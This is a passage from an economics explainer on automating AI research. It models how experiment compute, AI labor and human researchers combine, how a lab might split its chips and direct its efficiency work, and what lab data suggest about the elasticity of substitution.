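Tadepalli assumes instead that research tasks are complements and that some always need people, although the share that does can shrink toward zero. His model contains inference compute and human researchers but no experiment compute, so human labor is the input that the feedback loop cannot increase. AI progress raises efficiency, which lets the same chips do more on the tasks that AI systems already perform, and capability, which lets the systems perform additional tasks.

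The formula for effective human labor comes from the automation model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, with compute in place of capital. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, cutting the human share of tasks from 20 to 10 percent makes effective human labor 5.9 times as large. For effective human labor to triple every year with a constant staff, AI systems must take over 35 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

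Automation thus augments human labor in research, as Uzawa's theorem would require if people were the lagging input, but it does not add AI labor. Tadepalli shows that automation alone spreads a fixed supply of AI labor over more tasks, so progress eventually slows unless efficiency also rises. In his model, the slower of automation and efficiency growth determines whether growth can accelerate, just as the slower-growing effective input does in the research equation.

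If human labor, AI labor and experiment compute are all essential, a balanced path would usually require technology to augment two of them at once. Suppose research effort and AI labor triple every year, human labor doubles and experiment compute is fixed. Technology must then augment experiment compute threefold and human labor 1.5-fold each year.

### Three meanings of "compute-augmenting"

AI labor differs from machines in one awkward way, since it runs on the same kind of resource as the input that it is supposed to complement. The term "compute-augmenting" can therefore describe quite different improvements:

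| Improvement | Compute that it augments | Role in the research equation |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers need half as much compute | Inference compute | Doubles AI labor |
| An experiment needs half as much compute | Experiment compute | Doubles experiment efficiency |
| A model of given ability needs half as much training | Training compute | None directly, but allows a more capable model |

How technical change is labeled also depends on what a model treats as capital. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, count computing hardware as capital and human researchers as labor, and call gains in algorithmic efficiency "a good example of capital-augmenting technical progress." In the correspondence with Uzawa's theorem, AI labor takes the place of capital, and the same gains can add to its stock. Tadepalli compares these gains to population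 growth among automated researchers.

The choice of label has no consequences in Douglas and Verstyuk's model. Their function is Cobb-Douglas, with exponents of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on people, so a single technology term covers every kind of progress. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the difference between the first two rows of the table determines whether compute becomes a bottleneck.

A single software improvement can belong in several rows. A method that runs trained models with less compute reduces the compute needed for AI researchers and for experiments that consist mainly of running models. It helps much less with an experiment that trains a new model from scratch. The research equation has only one $A$, so it cannot represent these differences, and a theory of where laboratories direct their effort needs separate efficiencies.

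Because AI researchers and experiments run on the same chips, a company can also move chips from one use to the other, which a factory cannot do with machines and workers. When the same AI labor takes fewer chips and $\sigma$ is below 1, the best plan is to give experiments a larger fraction of the chips. With $\sigma$ at 0.83 and an even split at the start, a thousandfold gain in $A$ would raise that fraction to about 76 percent. This eases the bottleneck but cannot remove it, because even if the company eventually gave almost every chip to experiments, experiment compute would only double, and Davidson's ceiling would rise from 32 to 64.

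Davidson mentions a thought experiment in which unlimited AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that cognitive labor replaces compute entirely. But AI researchers run on chips, so their inference would use far more compute than running the experiment directly.

Almost any advance in AI software lets some computing power do more, so a prediction of "compute-augmenting" progress would be true but nearly uninformative. Uzawa's theorem requires, more narrowly, that experiments become more efficient as AI labor outgrows experiment compute. A company that halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher gets more from its chips, but it also makes experiment compute scarcer relative to AI labor.

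## 2025 to 2026: Where a research lab would direct its effort

Whitfill and Wu first presented their research equation in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader replied that more efficient software also reduces the compute an experiment needs, a point Davidson makes in his research note. Participants in the discussion then gave AI labor and experiments separate efficiencies, so that one could improve without the other.

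### Two efficiencies instead of one

Labor efficiency, $A_{cog}$, is the cognitive labor that a lab gets from a unit of inference compute. Experiment efficiency, $A_{exp}$, is the quantity written $D$ above. With $E$ for experiment compute and $K$ for inference compute as before, the two grow according to

$$\frac{dA_{exp}}{dt} = A_{exp}^{\phi_{exp}}\,F(A_{exp}E,\ A_{cog}K)^{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{dA_{cog}}{dt} = A_{cog}^{\phi_{cog}}\,F(A_{exp}E,\ A_{cog}K)^{\lambda}$$

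The same research effort raises both. The exponents $\phi_{exp}$ and $\phi_{cog}$ may differ, so one kind of progress can become difficult sooner than the other.

The commenters worked out when growth in labor efficiency becomes explosive with all compute fixed, setting aside the implausible case where $\phi_{cog}$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, both $\phi_{cog}+\lambda$ and $\phi_{exp}+\lambda$ must exceed 1, because complementary inputs tie research effort $F$ to whichever efficiency grows more slowly. If labor efficiency is slower, $F$ becomes proportional to $A_{cog}$, and $A_{cog}$ rises at a rate proportional to $A_{cog}^{\phi_{cog}+\lambda}$. If experiment efficiency is slower, the result depends on whether $\phi_{exp}+\lambda$ exceeds 1. If $\sigma$ is above 1, research effort follows the faster efficiency, so only one of the two sums needs to exceed 1.

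This requirement is much weaker than the original one for complements. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and both $\phi$'s are 0.3. Whitfill and Wu's equation then rules out an explosion if $\sigma$ is below 1. With two efficiencies, $\lambda + \phi$ is 1.1 for each, and software progress explodes whatever the value of $\sigma$.

Now suppose $\phi_{exp}$ is 0 and $\phi_{cog}$ is 0.4, so the sums are 0.8 and 1.2. With $\sigma$ below 1 there is no explosion, but growth can still speed up for a while. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study research sectors that feed one another and find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops overcome diminishing returns. In the test Cunningham and colleagues describe, one tabulates how strongly each stock of technology speeds up additions to every stock, itself included. Growth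 accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

In this example the eigenvalue is 1.05 when experiments and AI labor matter equally for research effort, but 0.87 when effort depends nine times as much on experiments as on AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI systems to be better at improving some parts of model development than others.

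A variant of the model keeps a single stock of ideas, $A$, but gives it two exponents, so that effective experiment compute is $A^{u}E$ and effective AI labor is $A^{v}K$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires both $\phi + \lambda u$ and $\phi + \lambda v$ to exceed 1, so the smaller of $u$ and $v$ sets the condition. If $\sigma$ equals 1, a weighted average of $u$ and $v$ replaces the smaller one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a model of this kind in which experiment compute is constant and cognitive labor is proportional to the level of software, so $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 1. The reader who objected to Whitfill and Wu's equation had $u = v = 1$ in mind.

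When $u$ is much smaller than $v$, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ determines how much the difference between them matters. With $\phi = 0.3$, $\lambda = 1$, $u = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, growth fades when $\sigma$ is below 1 and explodes when it is 1 and the two inputs have equal weights. People who use a Cobb-Douglas version of this variant sometimes argue that the elasticity is irrelevant, because it describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how ideas accumulate. They are right if ideas raise both kinds of efficiency.

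### Do the two efficiencies improve alike?

Whitfill and Wu agreed with the objection but pointed out that it assumes the same progress makes both uses of compute more effective. Another participant expected experiments to improve more slowly, because they consist mostly of training models, while AI labor consists of running them. The reply was that a better architecture lets both small and large training runs use less compute, so testing the next architecture should take less compute too. Experiments may also involve more running of models as research shifts toward producing data.

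Available measurements suggest that the efficiency of experiments is growing more slowly than that of AI labor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a doubling time of about 8 months for the efficiency of training language models and about 4 months for running them. If experiment efficiency doubled every 8 months and AI labor efficiency every 4, the ratio of labor efficiency to experiment efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.8 each year. That overstates the gap, because the 4-month figure includes cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins, and Forethought settles on 6 months for both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses 4.5 months for training and adds that inference efficiency may be growing even faster.

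Cunningham and colleagues also report an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Most experiments are smaller than the largest training runs, so they would have gained less.

### The best split of the chips

In all these models, research effort improves both efficiencies in proportions that nobody chooses. A lab can choose these proportions, as well as how many chips go to each use. The derivation below is based on the research equation and is not a published result. Tadepalli, whose model contains only inference compute, leaves the allocation of compute among its roles to future research.

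Let a lab have total compute $C$ and give a fraction $s_E$ of it to experiments and the rest to AI researchers. If the units of the two efficiencies absorb the constants, research effort is

$$F = \left[(A_{exp}\,s_E\,C)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (A_{cog}\,(1-s_E)\,C)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The lab moves chips from one use to the other until the last chip adds the same amount of effort in both. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_E$ to zero gives

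$$\frac{s_E}{1-s_E} = \left(\frac{A_{exp}}{A_{cog}}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Putting this split back into the formula for effort leaves

$$F = C\left(A_{exp}^{\,\sigma-1} + A_{cog}^{\,\sigma-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Effort is proportional to total compute, and the two efficiencies enter symmetrically. Differentiating once more shows that a 1 percent gain in experiment efficiency raises effort by $s_E$ percent, and a 1 percent gain in labor efficiency raises it by $1-s_E$ percent, where $s_E$ is the share of chips used for experiments and the rest are used for labor. Cunningham and colleagues use the general form of this rule, in which the elasticity of output with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending when a firm minimizes its costs.

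Suppose the two efficiencies start out equal, so that the lab splits its chips evenly, and labor efficiency then rises tenfold:

| $\sigma$ | Chips for experiments | Research effort rises | Effect of 1% more experiment efficiency | Effect of 1% more labor efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1.8-fold | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.3-fold | 0.76% | 0.24% |
| 0.83 | 59% | 2.8-fold | 0.59% | 0.41% |
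| 1 | 50% | 3.2-fold | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 9% | 5.5-fold | 0.09% | 0.91% |

In the row for $\sigma = 0.5$, each AI researcher needs a tenth of the chips it needed before. The lab uses some of the gain for more AI labor and moves about half of the chips that had run AI labor to experiments. If it had left the split at 50 percent, effort would have risen only 1.8-fold. In the top row, the inputs combine in fixed proportions and the formula becomes $F = C/(1/A_{exp} + 1/A_{cog})$, so the compute requirements of the two activities add up. Cunningham and colleagues use the same expression for two algorithms that a model needs side by side, and conclude that progress on one stalls unless the other improves.

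Spending shares measure the value of progress only if the lab keeps adjusting its split. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and labor efficiency has risen tenfold, but the lab still gives half of its chips to experiments. A manager who relied on the budget would conclude that a 1 percent gain in experiment efficiency raises research effort by 0.5 percent. The true figure is 0.91 percent, because the lab has far too much AI labor for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a firm does not optimize, its spending shares reflect its own beliefs about what the inputs are worth.

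### Kennedy's condition inside a lab

Suppose the lab picks the mix of research that raises effort fastest at the moment. It then maximizes

$$s_E\,g_{exp} + (1-s_E)\,g_{cog}$$

where $g_{exp}$ and $g_{cog}$ are the growth rates of the two efficiencies. This is Kennedy's objective with compute shares in place of the cost shares of capital and labor. The lab works on experiments up to the point where one more point of $g_{exp}$ costs it $s_E/(1-s_E)$ points of $g_{cog}$.

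When $\sigma$ is below 1, the lagging efficiency claims more chips, so improving it is worth more, and the lab directs its effort there. As a numerical example, let labor efficiency be ten times as high as experiment efficiency. Suppose the lab can triple both in a year if it divides its research evenly, or raise either one 4.7-fold if it neglects the other. Between these extremes, let the squares of the two growth rates, continuously compounded, add up to a constant. Kennedy's condition then makes the ratio of the growth rates equal to the ratio of the compute shares. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the lab follows this path:

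| Years | $A_{cog}/A_{exp}$ | Chips for experiments | Yearly growth of $A_{exp}$ | Yearly growth of $A_{cog}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 76% | 4.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 | 4.2 | 67% | 4.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 2.4 | 61% | 3.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 1.7 | 56% | 3.4-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 5 | 1.2 | 52% | 3.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Long run | 1 | 50% | 3-fold | 3-fold |

For the first few years, the lab works mainly on making experiments more efficient. This emphasis fades as experiments catch up, and in the long run the efficiency of both inputs grows at the same rate.

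Kennedy's economy behaves differently because capital grows along with output without any help from inventors. In the lab, a larger cluster provides more experiments and more AI labor in the same proportion, so only the two efficiencies can change the balance between them. The most similar older model is Solow's 1967 example, in which both inputs grow at given rates and progress augments both forever. In that example, the two rates of progress differ by the difference between the inputs' growth rates, which is zero for the lab.

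This agrees with the use of Uzawa's theorem in the previous example, where experiment efficiency had to triple every year because software efficiency did. The same path can be described as progress that augments only experiments, if AI researchers are counted as an input, or as progress that augments both uses of chips equally, if chips are counted instead. But the lab has to pay for progress in both software and experiment efficiency, so a prediction about the direction of its effort has to include both.

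### When one kind of progress predominates

The lab's researchers would permanently put more effort into experiment efficiency than labor efficiency if labor efficiency also improved without their work. For example, chip makers might design hardware that runs trained models faster, or a product team might cut the cost of serving customers and pass the method on. AI labor would then grow by itself, as capital does in Kennedy's economy. If labor efficiency tripled every year in this way, the lab's researchers would spend all their effort on tripling experiment efficiency.

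Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. They think AI systems will speed up research most where results are easy to check, as in optimizing inference but not in searching for better architectures. The faster AI systems reduce their own running costs, the more valuable it becomes to direct the remaining effort toward experiments.

A second possibility is that one kind of progress gets harder faster than the other. Suppose $\phi_{cog}$ is 0, $\phi_{exp}$ is $-1$, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If a lab always works where the return is highest, labor efficiency will have risen 46-fold by the time experiment efficiency has risen tenfold, and experiments will take 68 percent of the chips. Labor efficiency grows faster even though the lab puts more and more of its effort into experiments. Equal growth therefore also requires that the two kinds of progress become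 harder at the same pace.

With $\sigma$ above 1, raising an input's efficiency increases its share instead of reducing it. At $\sigma = 2$, a tenfold lead in labor efficiency cuts the experiment share to 9 percent, and a gain in labor efficiency is worth ten times as much as the same gain in experiment efficiency. If both are equally easy to improve, the lead widens until the lab hardly runs experiments. The efficiency that starts ahead stays ahead, as in Acemoglu's model with substitutes.

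Harder ideas can undo this. If each researcher adds to either efficiency in proportion to $A^{\phi}$, the percentage gain is proportional to $A^{\phi-1}$, and is larger for whichever efficiency lags. Multiplying by the compute shares gives the return to work on experiments relative to work on AI labor:

$$\left(\frac{A_{exp}}{A_{cog}}\right)^{\sigma+\phi-2}$$

The lab goes back to improving the lagging efficiency as long as $\sigma$ is below $2-\phi$. This threshold is the familiar 1 when $\phi = 1$, and 2 when $\phi = 0$. If $\phi = 0$, $\sigma = 1.5$ and labor efficiency has a tenfold lead, experiments get only 24 percent of the chips, but research on their efficiency still yields about three times as much as research on labor efficiency, because more easy gains remain. So a lab may still work on making experiments more efficient when labor and experiments are mildly substitutable. Estimates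 of $\sigma$ in AI research fall on both sides of 1, but by this formula the disagreement matters somewhat less for the direction of progress than for whether there is an explosion.

### Improvements that serve both uses

Many advances are not specific to one use of compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation in which a planner divides effective compute between training and inference, applies software progress to the entire stock of compute. In the two-efficiency model, this raises $A_{exp}$ and $A_{cog}$ by the same factor. The split of the chips does not change, and effort rises by that factor whatever $\sigma$ is. This progress is Hicks-neutral, so it has no direction.

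A 1 percent gain in both experiments and AI labor is equivalent to 1 percent more effort, because the two shares add up to one. If experiments take 76 percent of the chips, an improvement that helps only experiments must be 1.3 percent to match this, and one that helps only AI labor must be 4.2 percent. A lab would therefore choose general improvements unless specialized ones were easier to find by at least these margins. Methods that mainly speed up running trained models fall in between, since they also help experiments a little when those experiments run models.

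The more general a lab's improvements are, the less the theory of directed research explains about the lab. General improvements raise the two efficiencies, $A_{exp}$ and $A_{cog}$, in the same proportion, so they preserve the balance between them even if it is poor. Only specialized work can correct the balance, and only the difference between the two growth rates shows the size of the correction. A lab could in principle measure this difference by tracking how much compute a standard experiment takes and how much a standard unit of AI research work takes.

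A lab can also get more out of its experiments without any new technique. Forethought lists ways in which abundant AI researchers would do this, such as finding bugs before a run starts, concentrating on the most promising ideas, and stopping a run as soon as the important result is in. Each of these uses AI labor every time, so it substitutes labor for compute, which the elasticity $\sigma$ already covers. A rise in $A_{exp}$ means getting the same information from less compute with the same amount of AI labor. An analyst who counted all compute savings as technical progress would overestimate how far the lab had redirected its research.

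Labs may also move to fields that need fewer chips. Forethought mentions fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model as areas where experiments take little computing power. It also considers a shift from trained systems to ones that people or AIs design explicitly. This resembles Jones's account of production, in which a firm picks a technique that suits its inputs.

### Experiments that must match frontier scale

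The two efficiencies are no longer symmetric if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. General improvements in algorithms cancel out of Whitfill and Wu's formula for this case. In the two-efficiency model, $A_{exp}$ then equals $x$, the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs, divided by the training compute of the leading models, so for a given $x$ it falls as that compute grows.

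Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If training compute quadruples in a year while labor efficiency triples and $x$ stays the same, experiments fall behind AI labor by a factor of 12. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the lab starts with its chips split evenly between the two, the share that goes to experiments rises to 78 percent. The lab would then have a strong reason to learn how to extrapolate from small runs.

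Forethought points out that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. This supports a large $x$, but it concerns how a known recipe behaves at larger scale, and a new recipe is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at higher training compute. If so, small experiments would understate the value of the ideas that matter most, and the scale of experiments would become a bottleneck that better design could not remove.

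Commenters on Whitfill and Wu's post found a way around the formula. A lab can freeze the frontier by continuing to train models of a fixed ability, each of which needs less compute as algorithms improve. Near-frontier experiments then shrink at the same rate, so general improvements count as experiment efficiency again and the earlier result about equal growth holds. The lab's models do not become more capable in the meantime, and the commenters expected this to work only for a while. The approach would suit a lab that wants to build up a large stock of efficient algorithms before scaling them up.

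Forethought also raises a concern about holding hardware fixed. In the past, researchers could invent algorithms for scales of compute that nobody had used before, and each new scale brought its own easy discoveries. Without new scales, both kinds of progress might get harder faster than the historical record suggests. Forethought considers the question open and lowers its estimate of the returns to software research from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for this.

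### When experiments cannot improve further

A lab that wants to make experiments more efficient may find that it can't. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms are close to a natural limit. Low-level code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, experiment efficiency stops improving at ten times its starting level, and labor efficiency rises to a thousand times its starting level. The lab then uses 91 percent of its chips for experiments. Research effort is 33 times its starting level, and unlimited AI labor would add only another 21 percent. A given percentage gain in experiment efficiency would be worth ten times as much as the same gain in labor efficiency, but experiment efficiency can't improve any further. The compute shares show where progress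 would be valuable, but not whether it is possible.

From then on, effort grows only as fast as total compute, as in Restrepo's long run, but here because experiment efficiency has reached its limit. If labor efficiency reaches its limit first, experiments become plentiful, most chips go to AI researchers, and the remaining effort also has little to work on.

Forethought doubts that such limits are near. It argues that training the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so it should be possible to learn with much less. This is a reasonable argument about training efficiency. It applies to experiments that consist of training models, but less to those that measure how a finished system behaves over a long task.

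### A lab that plans instead of answering prices

In Acemoglu's model, patent profits steer researchers toward one input or the other. A lab has no such internal market, and its managers decide what people and AI systems work on. This difference matters little because the derivation of the split uses no prices. The chips are interchangeable, so using one for an experiment means giving up the AI labor it would otherwise supply, and a planner who wants the most research effort chooses the same shares as a firm that buys both inputs. In *GATE*, a planner also makes the choice.

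Unlike Kennedy's firms, a planner can look ahead. Suppose experiments take 50 percent of the chips today, but the lab expects a new way of running its models to make AI researchers ten times cheaper next year. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the experiment share will then be 76 percent. Improvements in experiments last, so they are worth working on now, even though the current split suggests that the two kinds of progress are equally valuable. Once the shares stop changing, looking ahead leads to the same choice as following the current split.

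Commercial aims can also pull a lab toward more efficient inference even when experiments limit its research. For example, a lab might use 40 percent of its compute for experiments, 10 percent for AI researchers and 50 percent to serve paying customers. If customers and AI researchers use the same inference software, a 1 percent gain in inference efficiency frees 0.6 percent of all chips at the current volume of work, while the same gain in experiments frees 0.4 percent. Counting only research compute, the gain in experiments frees four times as much as the gain in inference.

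The actual shares would show which way the incentives point, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute labs devote to AI systems that do research. They ask labs to publish this data, along with detailed figures for experiments. Until labs do, there are no starting values for the theory.

A lab can also direct effort toward training efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats this separately from inference efficiency, because training efficiency gives a lab more capable AI systems rather than a larger number of them. More capable systems could do better work per chip, which is like a rise in $A_{cog}$, or they could design better experiments, which is like a rise in $A_{exp}$. The larger of these effects would determine whether a more capable model relieves or worsens the shortage of experiments.

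### Parallelization as another direction

All these calculations assume that a lab can put any amount of research effort to use. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it cannot. Copying a factory doubles its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce each idea twice, and the second copy is worth nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

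Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, therefore adds an input he calls parallelization technology. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for dividing and combining their work. He gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

The exponent $\lambda$ in the research equation also accounts for duplicated work, but it doesn't limit how fast a large enough effort can make progress. Trammell's model caps the speed of progress at any given time, though better tools can raise the cap later. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements have to be found, installed and tested in several rounds.

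His model has three possible outcomes once AI systems do all research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the usual conditions for an explosion apply unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology that the research is about, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

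The value of an improvement to a lab depends on whether raw inputs or coordination is scarcer. While raw inputs are scarcer, the compute shares give the value of each efficiency gain, and better coordination adds nothing. Once coordination is scarcer, better coordination speeds up research and efficiency gains add nothing. Suppose a lab can usefully organize 10,000 AI researchers and has chips for 30,000. Halving the compute each researcher needs would let it run 60,000, but its research would be no faster.

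The lab could shift the spare chips to experiments, but these are limited by what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each run. When serial depth is the limit, a method that halves an experiment's duration is worth far more than one that only halves the chips it needs. The research equation has no variable for time, so both methods appear in it as a doubling of experiment efficiency.

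Labs can sometimes trade compute for time. In Forethought's example, a lab whose training runs take two months makes its algorithms 30 times as efficient. It can use a factor of 10 to train a larger system and a factor of 3 to finish in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that the length of training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. That conclusion holds if labs can keep trading compute for time, but serial depth limits how far they can do so.

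Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. He also expects a large one-time improvement when AI systems replace people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. A lab short of useful parallel work might therefore work on making its AI researchers more diverse, though this would not save compute.

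He says the value of this parameter has barely been studied. To measure it, he proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The current ceiling would be the point at which additional agents only repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much research on those tools can raise the ceiling.

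## 2024 to 2026: What data from AI companies show

A lab has good reason to make its experiments use less compute if AI labor cannot easily replace experiments and grows faster than the compute available for them. Both conditions are empirical, but labs publish few of the numbers needed to check them.

### Two estimates of σ from four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers from the spending choices that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

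When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per researcher. How much more depends on σ:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

$K_{res}$ is research compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ the average wage and $p$ the price of a unit of compute. The constant may differ between companies, so the estimate of σ comes from changes over time within each company. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so $H$ can stand for all cognitive labor.

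One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab with this σ uses 28 percent more compute per employee.

In their other version, only experiments near the size of the lab's leading models count. The price of such an experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a training run, so training compute enters the equation:

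$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{train} + \text{constant}$$

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that inputs are used in fixed proportions.

The two answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that the inputs are substitutes if the price of compute is used, and complements if the price of a frontier-scale experiment is used.

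Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods. The standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty, are in parentheses:

| Sample or method | σ, all research compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
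| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Price ratio predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but not the middle one. In the middle column, a different way of calculating compute prices changes the estimate of σ from far above 1 to slightly below it. In the sample from 2020 on, the estimate is too imprecise to exclude 1.

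The gap between the columns matters for the direction of research. In the two-efficiency model, a lab keeps working on the lagging efficiency as long as σ is below $2-\phi$. A σ near zero always meets this condition. A σ of 2.58 meets it only if $\phi$ is below −0.58, which would mean that improvements rapidly become harder to find.

### What the estimates assume about direction

Both versions leave out the efficiencies of experiments and researchers. If one includes them, a cost-minimizing lab chooses

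$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{A_{exp}}{A_H} + \text{constant}$$

where $A_H$ is the productivity of a human researcher. This equation is an extension of theirs, not a published result, and it shows how the two versions are related. The version with all research compute assumes that $A_{exp}/A_H$ never changes. The frontier version assumes that $A_{exp}$ falls in proportion to training compute.

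Suppose compute gets 30 percent cheaper relative to wages each year, and compute per employee grows 2.5-fold. If the ratio of experiment efficiency to researcher productivity is constant, σ must be about 2.6. But the same data also fit a σ of 0.5 if that ratio falls 4.4-fold a year, which is about as fast as training runs have grown. Prices and quantities alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases. Estimating σ therefore requires an assumption about how the efficiencies moved, which is what a theory of the direction of research is supposed to predict.

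### The quality of the data

Research compute is the least reliable data series because labs do not publish it. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year.

In the frontier version, this assumption removes research compute from the estimate. If $K_{res}$ is always a third of $K_{train}$, the same series appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate only compares headcount with training compute and prices. The −0.10 then means that a lab's headcount, for a given amount of training compute, hardly varied with the price of compute relative to wages, which is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assume a constant number of frontier experiments.

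The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Compute outside the final runs would then be nine times as large as compute for them, instead of a third as large. An error in the ratio's level would not affect the estimate of σ, because the constant absorbs it, but a change in the ratio over time would. If experiments took a growing share, σ in the version with all research compute would be even higher than 2.58.

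The other series have gaps too:

- The headcounts include product and operations staff, which matters if the mix has changed.
- Reliable wages exist only for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- They had to guess which chips each company used in each year.
- Prices, training runs and staff all rose or fell steadily over the decade, so 27 observations contain little independent variation.

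Better data would come from an experiment in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and also a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, twice the researchers raise research effort by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent when it is 2, a difference that few managers could judge. Ten times the researchers would raise effort 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold when it is 2.

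### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of what goes into AI research:

| Input | Growth per year | Share of spending or compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, worldwide | 3.3-fold | |
| Training compute of notable models | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 | 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 (final runs) |
| Compute outside final training runs | no separate estimate | 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 |
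| Staff at leading labs | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 | about a third of the cost of training models |
| Inference compute for research | no estimate | no estimate |

The 90 percent is unlikely to be specific to one company, since estimates for Chinese developers and for the open OLMo 3 models give similar ratios. Cunningham and colleagues count the whole 90 percent as experiments, although they note that nobody outside the labs knows what it consists of.

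These figures are consistent with the claim that research effort triples every year. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while compute accounts for two thirds and grows 3.3-fold, the weighted average is about threefold.

They also show that the premise of the theory did not hold in the past. Chips grew faster than staff, so compute was becoming more plentiful relative to cognitive labor. With σ below 1, a lab in that position would have gained increasingly more from making its researchers productive and less from reducing the compute each experiment needed. The result is different if only frontier-scale experiments count. Davidson described a decline in their number, which came to roughly a quarter a year at the rates in the table.

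In either case, the level of the shares suggests a larger gain from improving experiments than from improving researchers' productivity. If a third of research money goes to staff and 90 percent of the rest to experiments, making experiments 1 percent more efficient is worth nearly twice as much as making researchers 1 percent more productive. This estimate assumes that labs divide their money well and combines a cost share for training models with a compute share for one company.

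### AI agents' share of research compute

In 2026 OpenAI published the first data for the row missing from the table. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months.

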